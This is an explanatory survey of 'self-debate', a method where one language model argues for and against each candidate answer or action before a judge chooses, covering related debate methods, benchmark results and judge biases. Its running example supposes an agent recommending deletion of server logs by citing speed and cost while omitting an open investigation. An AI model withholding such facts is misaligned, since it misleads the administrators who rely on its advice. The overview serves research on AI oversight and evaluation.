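# Self-debate: how one language model argues for and against its options and chooses among them

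## What self-debate is and how it differs from related methods

Self-debate is a method for choosing among options in which one language model argues for and against each. The model first lists the options, called candidates, which may be answers to a question, claims, actions or draft replies. It then writes a case for and a case against each candidate. A judge, which may be the same model, another model or a person, reads the arguments and picks a winner. Some versions use a formula to pick instead.

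The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "agent" to mean a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Suppose an AI agent runs a server whose disk is nearly full. The agent can delete the old logs or move them to slower storage.

| Candidate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete the old logs | Frees space in seconds and costs nothing | The logs may matter to an open investigation |
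| B: move them to slower storage | Keeps the records | Takes an hour and costs money |

If someone simply asks the agent what to do, it could recommend A by accurately describing A's speed and price, without ever mentioning the investigation. Self-debate requires the model to argue against A as well, but it doesn't guarantee a good argument. The model could still leave out the investigation or invent one.

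Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, describe a general form of the procedure. For each possible answer to a question, the model writes one argument for accepting it and one for rejecting it. It then ranks these pairs of arguments and returns the answer whose pair ranks highest. If the question comes without options, the model first proposes some. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy explicitly assume that the right answer should have the strongest argument, but they suspect that this assumption sometimes fails. On their tests of social bias, larger models did not always improve with the method, possibly because arguing for a wrong answer led a model to choose it when it could have answered directly.

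### The basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts writing, including the instructions, the question and any earlier conversation. The model keeps nothing between calls, so a second call can respond to the first only if somebody puts the first call's text into the second prompt. Most of the distinctions below depend on whether somebody does this.

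At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Sampling means drawing one fragment at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and when it is above zero, the same prompt can produce A on one run and B on the next.

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Self-debate also makes a model write before it answers. According to Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, chain-of-thought reasoning relies on the assumption that steps supporting an answer are enough, while arguing both sides allows for the possibility that a counterargument is stronger than the answer the chain would have reached.

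That contrast has blurred because developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long chains of thought, which contain a good deal of argument. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected chains on 8,262 problems and had another language model label them. After adjusting for length, shifts to an alternative viewpoint were 21 percentage points more common in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Sharp conflicts between viewpoints were 29 points more common in QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, than in its ordinary counterpart. So a reasoning model often argues with itself unprompted. But it doesn't have to argue both for and against every candidate, and its arguments are mixed in with the rest of the chain, where an outside judge would have trouble weighing them.

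Majority vote, also called self-consistency, uses repeated sampling instead of argument. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method, which samples several chains of thought for one question and keeps the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. If each sample is right more than half the time, a large enough vote is almost always right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that even 30% accuracy per sample can be enough, provided the right answers agree and the wrong ones are scattered. It reports that PaLM-540B, an older Google model, got 56.5% of grade-school mathematics problems right with one chain and 74.4% with a vote of 40.

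The vote goes wrong when many of the chains make the same error. Suppose the agent answers the disk question 20 times and the investigation comes up in only seven of the chains. The vote may well go to deletion, and a thousand more samples would probably not change it. Self-debate is supposed to help in such cases, but it takes extra calls or longer outputs, so it has to beat a vote given the same resources. An equal-compute comparison tests this by giving both methods the same number of model calls or tokens (the text fragments that models read and write).

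When the judge is an outsider, the most relevant comparison is usually consultancy, in which the judge hears one model argue for an assigned answer, with no opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate, where the judge reads an exchange between a proposer and a critic, with consultancy, where the judge reads only what the consultant wrote, and direct answering, where the judge sees only the problem. Double consultancy gives the judge a separate case for each answer, written without seeing the other case. Debate adds rebuttal, in which one side reads the other's argument and writes a response to it. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), for example, an "Advocate" praises an essay on one marking criterion, and a "Skeptic" reads both the essay and the Advocate's argument before writing its critique.

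Judges are well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so that answers they give at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had judges give probabilities so that they could express low confidence when they had learned little from a debate. The reasoning was that debate can be useful even though it cannot settle every question, as long as judges avoid being confidently wrong in ways a debater could exploit.

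A preference judgement is a rater's decision about which of two responses is better. The rater may be a person or another model, and developers use these judgements to train and evaluate models. Self-debate applies directly to this task because the two responses are the candidates to argue for and against.

### Two origins, in 2018 and 2023

Debate between models started as a safety proposal. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents receive a question or a proposed action, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

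In their example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but the first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, not every consideration about the two places. Irving and colleagues compared this to the board game Go. A novice cannot assess a move by the champion program AlphaZero, but can ask another copy of the program for a countermove, then a counter to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

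In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force anyone to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments don't give debaters this choice. For example, the prompts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assign each debater a statement and forbid it to concede for three rounds. The 2018 debates are also part of training. A trained system can simply state its answer, although Irving and colleagues remark in passing that agents could also simulate debates after training to strengthen their answers. That remark is the closest the proposal comes to self-debate.

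*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023, removes the judge. Several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes an updated one, and the process repeats. Most of the experiments use three copies and two rounds. If the copies still disagree at the end, the majority answer wins.

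One example from Du and colleagues is a word problem about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answers 225 gems and another answers 595, which is correct. After reading the other solution, the first copy corrects its count of the rubies but still gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. In the next round it answers 595. Du and colleagues found that the copies tended to agree with each other rather readily, and that they could make debates longer or shorter by rewording the instruction about how much weight to give the other copies' solutions.

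Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, calls the two purposes debate for oversight and debate for answer generation. The 2018 proposal is meant to help a judge who may be unable to work out or check the answer alone, while the 2023 method is meant to make the models' own answer more accurate. Success at one is no evidence of success at the other, since arguments can inform a person without changing the model's answer. Self-debate can serve either purpose. The agent can use its four arguments about the logs to make a better decision itself, or send them to the system administrator to help the administrator make one.

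### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

The simplest way to run a self-debate is to ask for both sides in one prompt. The model writes the cases for and against A, then those for and against B, and then its choice, all in one response. The earlier text stays in the model's context, so the case for A can influence the case for B. *iMAD* (2025) uses a prompt close to this. The model answers a multiple-choice question, argues against its own answer, and then confirms a choice with confidence scores for both lines of reasoning. This is about half a self-debate, because the model argues both for and against only the answer it prefers.

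In self-debate, the model can also write each argument in a separate call, without access to the others. For the disk, this means four calls, one per argument, and a last step in which a judge reads all four. The arguing step closely resembles the set-up in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), where researchers prompted each advocate model for the most convincing arguments for one party or the other in 15 legal disputes. Each model produced 300 arguments, half for each side.

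When copies of one model exchange rebuttals, the method is multi-agent debate, even though a single model writes every line. For example, one copy defends deleting the logs and another defends moving them. The second copy reads the first's claim that deletion has no downside and replies that it would lose evidence in an open investigation.

Debate between different models is also multi-agent debate, but the participants have had different training, which has its own effects. Qian ran two-member committees on opinion questions and told some members to stress-test each other's positions. When given this instruction, members reported leaning towards disagreement in 12.0% of replies if they were copies of one model and 43.7% if they came from different model families.

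Papers use "debate" for different methods, so the label alone is a poor guide to what a researcher did. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), "self-debate" means training one model to discriminate between differing answers that it sampled itself. In *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), "debate" means running one model for repeated rounds, with earlier answers included in the input to later rounds. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition even of multi-agent debate, so they wrote their own. It requires at least two agents that can put opposing arguments over multiple rounds, and it excludes self-reflection by one agent and one-way feedback.

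Self-debate and multi-agent debate can both use a single set of weights, the numbers inside a model that training fixes, so shared weights don't distinguish them. Among the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues extracted from their studies, 81.5% used one underlying model for all agents and 27.8% mixed models, with some doing both. Defining self-debate by shared weights would therefore include most of the multi-agent literature.

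We can't identify self-debate by counting the running copies either. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that one model playing all the roles in turn produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate copies would. The main condition is that each step has the same instructions, visible history and rules for generating text in both cases. Any outside tools must also behave predictably, and the order of turns may depend only on what is visible.

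Self-debate and multi-agent debate differ in what the model could read when it wrote each argument and what the prompt told it to do with that text. In self-debate, an argument addresses a candidate, while in multi-agent debate it at least partly addresses what another participant wrote. Some methods fall between the two. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) describes Solo Performance Prompting, in which a single agent mimics an internal debate, so one call may contain both the arguments and the replies to them.

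The proof applies when every step has access to the same history, so it does not cover four separate calls that lack access to each other's outputs. If the calls are merged into one conversation, the model reads the case for deletion before arguing against it, and its arguments may therefore differ even though its weights are the same.

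## Writing the case for and against each candidate

A model needs a list of options before it can argue for and against them. Benchmarks usually supply this list, as do yes-or-no questions. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy had the model generate its own candidates, reasoning that a model with enough knowledge to answer a question should also generate the right answer as a candidate.

That assumption often fails on obscure facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, to three small open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct, and they added the true answer by hand where the model had not produced it. On 9% of the questions,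 the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. In those cases, a self-debate over the model's own candidates would have compared only wrong answers, although the model had internal information that identified the right one.

Supplying the list of options avoids this problem, but it also gives away information. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion weights scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to answer in free text. Most models beat chance when shown only the options, without the question. A method that does well on supplied options may therefore do much worse when the model has to write its own.

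Seeing the options can also make a model less accurate. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models did substantially better on *HiToM*, a benchmark about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs, when the options were removed. When the options were shown, the models often abandoned step-by-step deduction and looked for superficial reasons to support one of them. A self-debate prompt asks for a reason to support every option, so it could encourage the same habit on problems that straightforward deduction would solve. The options did help Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, and its score fell from 0.557 to 0.510 without them.

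### When the right answer is not on the list

Suppose the best way to deal with the full disk is to compress the logs, but the agent's list contains only deleting them and moving them. Comparing the cases for those two options will not bring up compression unless one of the arguments mentions it. Strong cases against both might suggest that an option is missing, but if the prompt tells the model to choose from the list, it will probably do so.

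The model's confidence also gives little warning that every option is wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports a test on lists with every correct choice removed. The models' mean confidence in the option they picked was still 0.49 to 0.71 on general-knowledge questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and 0.74 to 0.87 on a tool-selection dataset and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

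Adding "none of the above" helped when the wrong options were easy to dismiss. The models selected it for at least 93% of lists of random choices. When the original wrong options remained, the models selected it for 79% to 88% of the HotpotQA lists but only 7% to 37% of the court lists.

Reasoning models have this trouble too. In the cases where Raman and colleagues replaced the right answer with "No other option is correct", a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 picked that option 58% of the time. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that recalculated repeatedly until their answer matched one of the listed numbers. A Gemma model made errors over a "something else" option in about 29% of its multiple-choice outputs, and a Llama model did so in about 14%.

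Writing a case against every option might make a model more likely to reject the whole list. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy could have tested this with their 60 questions in which "None of the Answers are Correct" replaced the right option, but they published no separate score for those questions. A sensible precaution is to make "none of these" a candidate with its own case for and against. For the disk agent, that candidate could be to leave the logs alone and ask the administrator.

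### What the prompt asks for

The prompt in *Let's Argue Both Sides* ends the question with a short instruction to argue both sides of every choice and then select one based on the strongest argument. In a second variant, the model must also identify each argument's implicit assumptions before selecting. These are whatever else must be true for the choice to follow from the question. For example, the case for deleting the logs assumes that nobody needs them. A model that writes this down is more likely to take the investigation into account.

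The paper's pseudocode uses a separate prompt for each argument, then passes all the arguments to a ranking step. But in the experiments, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy used the single instruction, so the model wrote all the arguments and its choice in one response. This takes little compute, but the order of the arguments may affect the choice.

Separate calls keep the arguments apart, but a model may refuse to argue for a candidate, which leaves that candidate without a case. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to exam questions, each in an isolated session. Some models refused often, including Llama 3.1 8B, which turned down 41.3% of the requests, while GPT-5.1 turned down only 0.1%. A refusal is weak evidence that the model knows the candidate is wrong, because the models refused almost as often on questions they got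 wrong (11.6%) as on questions they got right (13.5%).

The way the next call introduces the arguments can also affect the model's choice. Nikeghbal and colleagues showed the arguments to models that had just answered correctly, then repeated the question. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session made it abandon its correct answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. Separate calls make it possible to leave out who wrote the arguments, which a one-pass prompt can't do because the arguments are visibly part of the model's own response. Asking for longer arguments made little difference on average. The models gave up 48.4% of their correct answers after a one-sentence argument and 50.2% after a ten-sentence argument.

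The *iMAD* prompt uses less compute because the model only has to critique its first answer. It raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 7.2% over ordinary chain of thought. On medical questions it increased the average length from 1,222 to 1,300 tokens. The model never has to defend the answers it did not choose, which may be an advantage if those defences lead it to wrong answers.

### Nine models on nine tasks

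*Let's Argue Both Sides* is still the most direct test of the full procedure, although its models are from 2024 and none is a reasoning model. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy ran both variants on nine models, from Qwen2 1.5B to Llama 3 70B. They compared the results with those from two other prompts, one that had the model give only its answer and a chain-of-thought prompt that had it think about each option step by step. The chain-of-thought prompt is a demanding comparison because it already takes the model through every option.

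These are the scores of GPT-4o mini, in percent, on eight of the nine tasks. The ninth, AlpacaEval, concerns agreement with human preferences.

| Task | Answer only | Chain of thought | Both sides | Both sides with assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 82.5 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) | 77.5 | 77.5 | 71.6 | 70.3 |
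| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (common misconceptions) | 66.1 | 65.5 | 56.4 | 58.3 |
| TruthfulQA, generation (the model writes its answer) | 66.2 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Formal Fallacies (whether an argument is valid) | 53.2 | 63.2 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| IBM-30K (rating the quality of arguments) | 55.8 | 51.3 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| StereoSet (stereotypes) | 75.5 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.2 |
| DiFair (gender bias) | 83.6 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 73.2 |

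Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy report that, across all 81 combinations of model and task, at least one variant beat both simpler prompts in 38 and beat chain of thought in 47. Counting the better of two variants favours the method, because it has two chances to win each comparison. If all four prompts were equally good and their scores varied independently, one of the two variants would come first in about 40 combinations and at least one would beat chain of thought in 54. If the two variants always scored the same as each other, those numbers would be 27 and about 40. The reported counts fall between these two cases, so they are roughly what one would expect if arguing both sides made no difference overall. Individually, the plain variant beat chain of thought in 41 combinations and the variant with assumptions did so in 38.

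The size of the wins is more encouraging. The better variant led by 15.4 points on average where the method beat chain of thought, and trailed by 7.0 where it lost. But the large gains are concentrated in a few tasks. The plain variant beat chain of thought for every model on IBM-30K, a task that consists of judging arguments, by about 14 points on average. (Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 1.5B have identical scores there under all four prompts, which looks like a copying error.) On DiFair, some small models made large gains, with Gemma 2B rising from 12.7% to 55.4%. On CommonsenseQA, the plain variant did worse than chain of thought for eight of the nine models, and Llama 3 8B dropped from 71.4% to 64.1%.

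GPT-4o mini's gain on TruthfulQA generation, from 82.3% to 91.9%, should be treated with some caution because the model graded its own answers. On the multiple-choice version of the benchmark, which doesn't need a model to grade it, arguing both sides lowered its score by about nine points.

### Do stronger models argue too well for wrong answers?

The average gain over chain of thought shrank from about 3 points for the smallest models to about 1 for the largest. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that large models argue more convincingly for wrong options than small models do, which makes the right one harder to pick out.

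The evidence for this trend is weak. Averaged by model, the published scores rise by 8.8 points for Gemma 2B and 0.7 for Qwen2 1.5B, and fall by 0.7 for Phi-3, so the small models' advantage comes almost entirely from Gemma 2B. There are only two large models, Llama 3 70B and Aya 35B, and without IBM-30K, arguing both sides would have slightly lowered the average scores of both.

*Who Flips?* allows a more direct check of the explanation because its experiments separate the model that writes a bad argument from the model that reads it. Using questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that covers 57 subjects, Nikeghbal and colleagues found that the strongest models did write the most persuasive wrong arguments. For each question, they identified the argument that had changed the most models' answers. GPT-5.1 had written 24.4% of these arguments and Llama 3.1 8B had written 3.7%, though Llama's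 frequent refusals probably account for some of the gap.

The other half of the explanation fits the results poorly. When models read their own arguments for a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5%. Small models may write weak arguments, but those arguments still misled this one. The models that argued best for wrong answers were also the hardest to mislead. Across all the pairings, which model read the argument explained 76.7% of the variation in how often answers changed, and which model wrote it explained 12.0%.

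Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy leave to future work the idea of having a weak model write the arguments and a strong one rank them. If the pattern in *Who Flips?* holds here too, most of the benefit would come from the strong ranker, and the results would be little worse if it wrote the arguments too.

This may not carry over completely to self-debate. The readers in *Who Flips?* saw one argument for one wrong answer, without a rebuttal or a case for the right answer, so a full self-debate should mislead them less often. Nikeghbal and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes. A long chain of thought might help a model spot its own bad arguments, or lead it to produce more of them. Results also varied widely by subject. Averaged over the seven models, wrong arguments succeeded 20.9% of the time in elementary mathematics and 80.8% of the time on moral disputes, which can't be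 checked by calculation.

### Arguing against one's own view

Moral disputes also make it easiest to find out which side a model favours before it argues. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, about moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They asked each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model took a stable position. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners. All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand.

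A second test seems to support the opposite conclusion. GPT-5 compared individual arguments that the same model had written for and against its own position, without being told which were which. It rated the arguments against that position as clearer and more relevant, and tended to prefer their evidence.

The results may be compatible because the debate judge chose partly by which position it favoured, not only by the quality of the arguments. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, even though the researchers varied which model argued for which side. Carro and colleagues think that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge and the debaters tend to favour the same side, whoever defends that side will win more often, even with slightly worse arguments.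 The researchers also mention that people find lying effortful and tell more elaborate stories when they lie, but they are unsure whether anything similar happens in a language model.

The ratings of individual arguments are the more troubling result for self-debate, which relies on the right answer having the strongest argument. If a model argues against its own position at least as well as for it, a judge who goes by clarity and evidence could easily prefer the side the model would have rejected. The study can't show how often that preference would be a mistake, because these questions had no correct answers.

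### Arguing against an action before taking it

A bad action can do damage before anyone can correct it. *Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a web-browsing agent, built on GPT-4, that questions each action before taking it. The agent splits its task into subtasks and proposes an action, then answers a follow-up prompt about what to do if that action is wrong. It stores these alternatives, carries out its first choice and checks whether the result fits the subtask. If not, it goes back and tries an alternative. In one task, the agent has to find the colour of a picture frame that a customer bought in November, and the order history shows three orders from that month. The agent opens one and keeps the other two in reserve.

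The researchers tested the agent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. After seven rounds, the agent had completed 23.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% for an agent that used tree search and 19.8% for one that planned and acted without preparing alternatives. Its lead over tree search was only six or seven tasks, but it needed fewer new plans, 0.64 per task compared with 1.16.

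This method only loosely resembles self-debate, because the agent names an alternative to its first choice without writing down what might be wrong with that choice. The agent must also be able to return to an earlier state, so the method works for browsing web pages but wouldn't help an agent that had already deleted the logs.

*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has the agent criticise its whole plan before carrying out any of it. The critic works from a list of common planning errors. To make the list, the researchers collected tasks on which an agent had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and had a language model work out what the failed plans had in common. After some editing by hand, three errors remained: not checking an answer against every condition in the task, choosing a tool that can't do the job, and reading sources too superficially. If the critic finds one of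 these in a plan, the agent revises the plan. The agent can also make a new plan when it gets stuck, which goes through the same check.

The test used the 165-question validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. PreFlect raised the score of an agent running on GPT-4.1 from 46.1% to 58.2% and increased the cost by 17.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, the score rose from 50.3% to 59.4%, so criticising the plan first can help even a model that already reasons at length.

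Most of the improvement depended on the list of errors. Without it, the GPT-4.1 agent scored 50.3%, hardly better than its 49.7% with two older methods of self-criticism. Telling a model to look for problems in its plan seems to achieve little unless the model is also told which problems to look for. The critic may also be too severe, since it found serious errors in 74% of the plans. It was not instructed to defend a plan or argue for an alternative, as a full self-debate would require.

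The paper gives the accidental deletion of an important file as a reason to criticise plans early. But GAIA grades only the final answer, so its scores don't show whether the method prevents such accidents. For the disk agent, a list of past errors could include deleting records without checking whether anyone still needs them. The model would then consider the investigation every time it argued against deletion, even when it would not have thought to do so unaided.

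## Choosing from the arguments and estimating confidence

After the agent has argued for and against both deleting the logs and moving them, it has to choose an option based on those four arguments. Some methods score each argument and combine the scores with a formula. More often, the model reads the arguments and judges them without a formula.

### Lists, pairs and probabilities

The simplest way to choose is to have the model rank all the candidates in one list, as in the pseudocode by Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy. In their variant with assumptions, the model ranks each candidate by how plausible it is that all its assumptions hold at once. Ranking takes one call however many candidates there are, but it gives only their order, not how far apart they are.

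The model can instead compare candidates in pairs. It reads the arguments about two of them, picks the one with the better case, and repeats this for every other pair. The candidate with the most wins is the final choice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of models as judges, points out that the number of pairs grows quadratically. Five candidates need 10 comparisons, and ten need 45. The results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the program needs a rule for breaking ties.

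The third way is to read off the probability that the model gives each option. The prompt contains the question, the labelled options and the arguments, and it stops just where the model would write the letter of its choice. The model computes a raw score for every possible next token. The program takes the scores for the letters A and B, converts them into probabilities that add up to 100%, and picks the higher one:

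P(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

Here a and b are the raw scores, and T is a temperature that researchers fit on questions with known answers so that the probabilities match the model's accuracy. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that 3.3 worked best for the open model Gemma 3 12B. If the raw scores are 4 for A and 1 for B, the model chooses A at either temperature, but A's probability is 95% at a temperature of 1 and 71% at 3.3.

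Without such a correction, the probabilities are often too extreme in models trained to act as assistants. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, read option probabilities from six open models before and after that training. On MMLU questions, the training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. Many companies don't release these probabilities, so users have to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

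### Swapping the order

All of these procedures put the candidates in some order, and the order can affect the result. Suppose the agent runs the disk question twice, with the options and their arguments swapped the second time, and gets these probabilities:

| Order in the prompt | Delete the logs | Move the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete first | 70% | 30% |
| Move first | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 55% | 45% |

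The option presented first wins in both runs. It gets 65% on average, so going first adds 15 points. Each option goes first once, so averaging the two runs cancels this bonus and leaves a slight preference for deletion. The cancellation is exact only if the bonus is the same size in both runs. If the program receives only the verdicts, it has one for each option and can't determine which is ahead. Zheng and colleagues suggest the cautious rule of counting a win only if the judge prefers the same candidate in both orders, and otherwise calling a tie. A tie would be a good reason for the agent to ask the administrator.

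This precaution was important with the models of 2023. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8% of the time. Newer models vary widely in how much they favor one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers in March and April 2026, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first position in 50% of its verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Seven of the models, including GPT-5.4, ran with their built-in reasoning switched off and might do better with it on.

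A small average can hide many reversals, because a judge may favour the first position on some questions and the second on others. Across the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for this, swapping the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on the chatbot answers and 17% on a harder benchmark of questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's reversal rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed fewer verdicts on the harder questions. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order has the strongest effect when the candidates are close in quality. Self-debate could make the options seem closer, since it asks the model to make a good case for each one.

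Repeating a prompt doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias of the 21 models, yet its answers were almost perfectly consistent when Norman and colleagues repeated their prompts. A fixed correction wouldn't work, because the direction of the bias can change with the task and the model. When GPT-4o-mini compared summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second position both times in 273 cases and the first position both times in 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Most of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot responses, favoured the second version, but Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first and GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference.

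Position bias may be smaller when the model ranks all the options in one list. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 15,000 rankings of five responses each. A response ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on its position in the prompt, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. Five responses can appear in 120 orders, so shuffling them at random is more practical than trying every order.

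### Long arguments and earlier answers

Judges can also favour an argument because it is long. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one by repeating the list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

Recent measurements differ on how much of this bias remains. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a strong preference for padded answers in two of the same models. On its scale, where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer text, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a slight preference for the shorter text, at −0.12.

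*Judging the Judges* added filler to one answer, which isolates the effect of length, whereas Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs that also differed in other ways. The filler test is probably the better guide for self-debate, where a model could easily write more for the side it already favours. Giving every argument the same word limit would help, as long as the limit leaves room for everything relevant. When *Judging the Judges* shortened answers by cutting real content, each of its five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

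If the model answers the question before it argues, that first answer can influence its final choice too. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. A second prompt then either gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, or left the advice blank, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the second prompt showed its first answer, and in 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". The effect disappeared when they showed the answer but attributed it to a different model, so Gemma wasn't simply repeating whatever answer was in the prompt. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also stuck to their own answers more when they could see them.

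When the first answer was hidden, however, Gemma gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the stated accuracy of the advice justified, compared with 1.1 times for advice that agreed. The advice was an answer without any argument, so these results may not apply to self-debate. But a model debating itself might also give more weight to a case against a candidate than to an equally good case for it. The *iMAD* prompt, in which a model answers and then criticises its answer in the same response, could be subject to both effects.

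### "Think Twice Before Trusting"

The agent also needs to know how confident it should be, since it could delete the logs if it is 95% sure and ask the administrator if it is 55% sure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, use arguments for several candidates to estimate confidence in one answer. The model has already answered the question, and the method estimates how likely that answer is to be right:

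1. In a separate call for each candidate, the model writes a justification for why that candidate could be correct.
2. A new prompt shows the model all the justifications together as "possible explanations" and asks for its best guesses, with a probability for each.
3. The same prompt runs again with the justifications in reverse order.
4. The average of the two probabilities for the original answer is the confidence score.

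A question with five options therefore takes seven calls. The method is about half of a self-debate, because the model argues for every option but never directly against one.

Li and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-3.5, with 300 questions from each of six datasets. They measured AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In the table, "vote" means the share of 30 chains of thought that agreed with the answer, and "direct" means asking for guesses and probabilities without justifications.

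| Dataset | AUROC: vote | AUROC: direct | AUROC: Think Twice | AUROC: Think Twice, one order only | Calibration error: direct | Calibration error: Think Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 75.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 0.242 | 0.045 |
| Flipkart (product reviews) | 72.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 71.7 | 0.131 | 0.015 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 66.7 | 63.6 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 0.089 | 0.157 |
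| HANS (the same, with misleading wording) | 59.4 | 53.3 | 69.9 | 60.7 | 0.273 | 0.022 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 81.8 | 69.4 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.7 | 76.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 0.060 | 0.016 |

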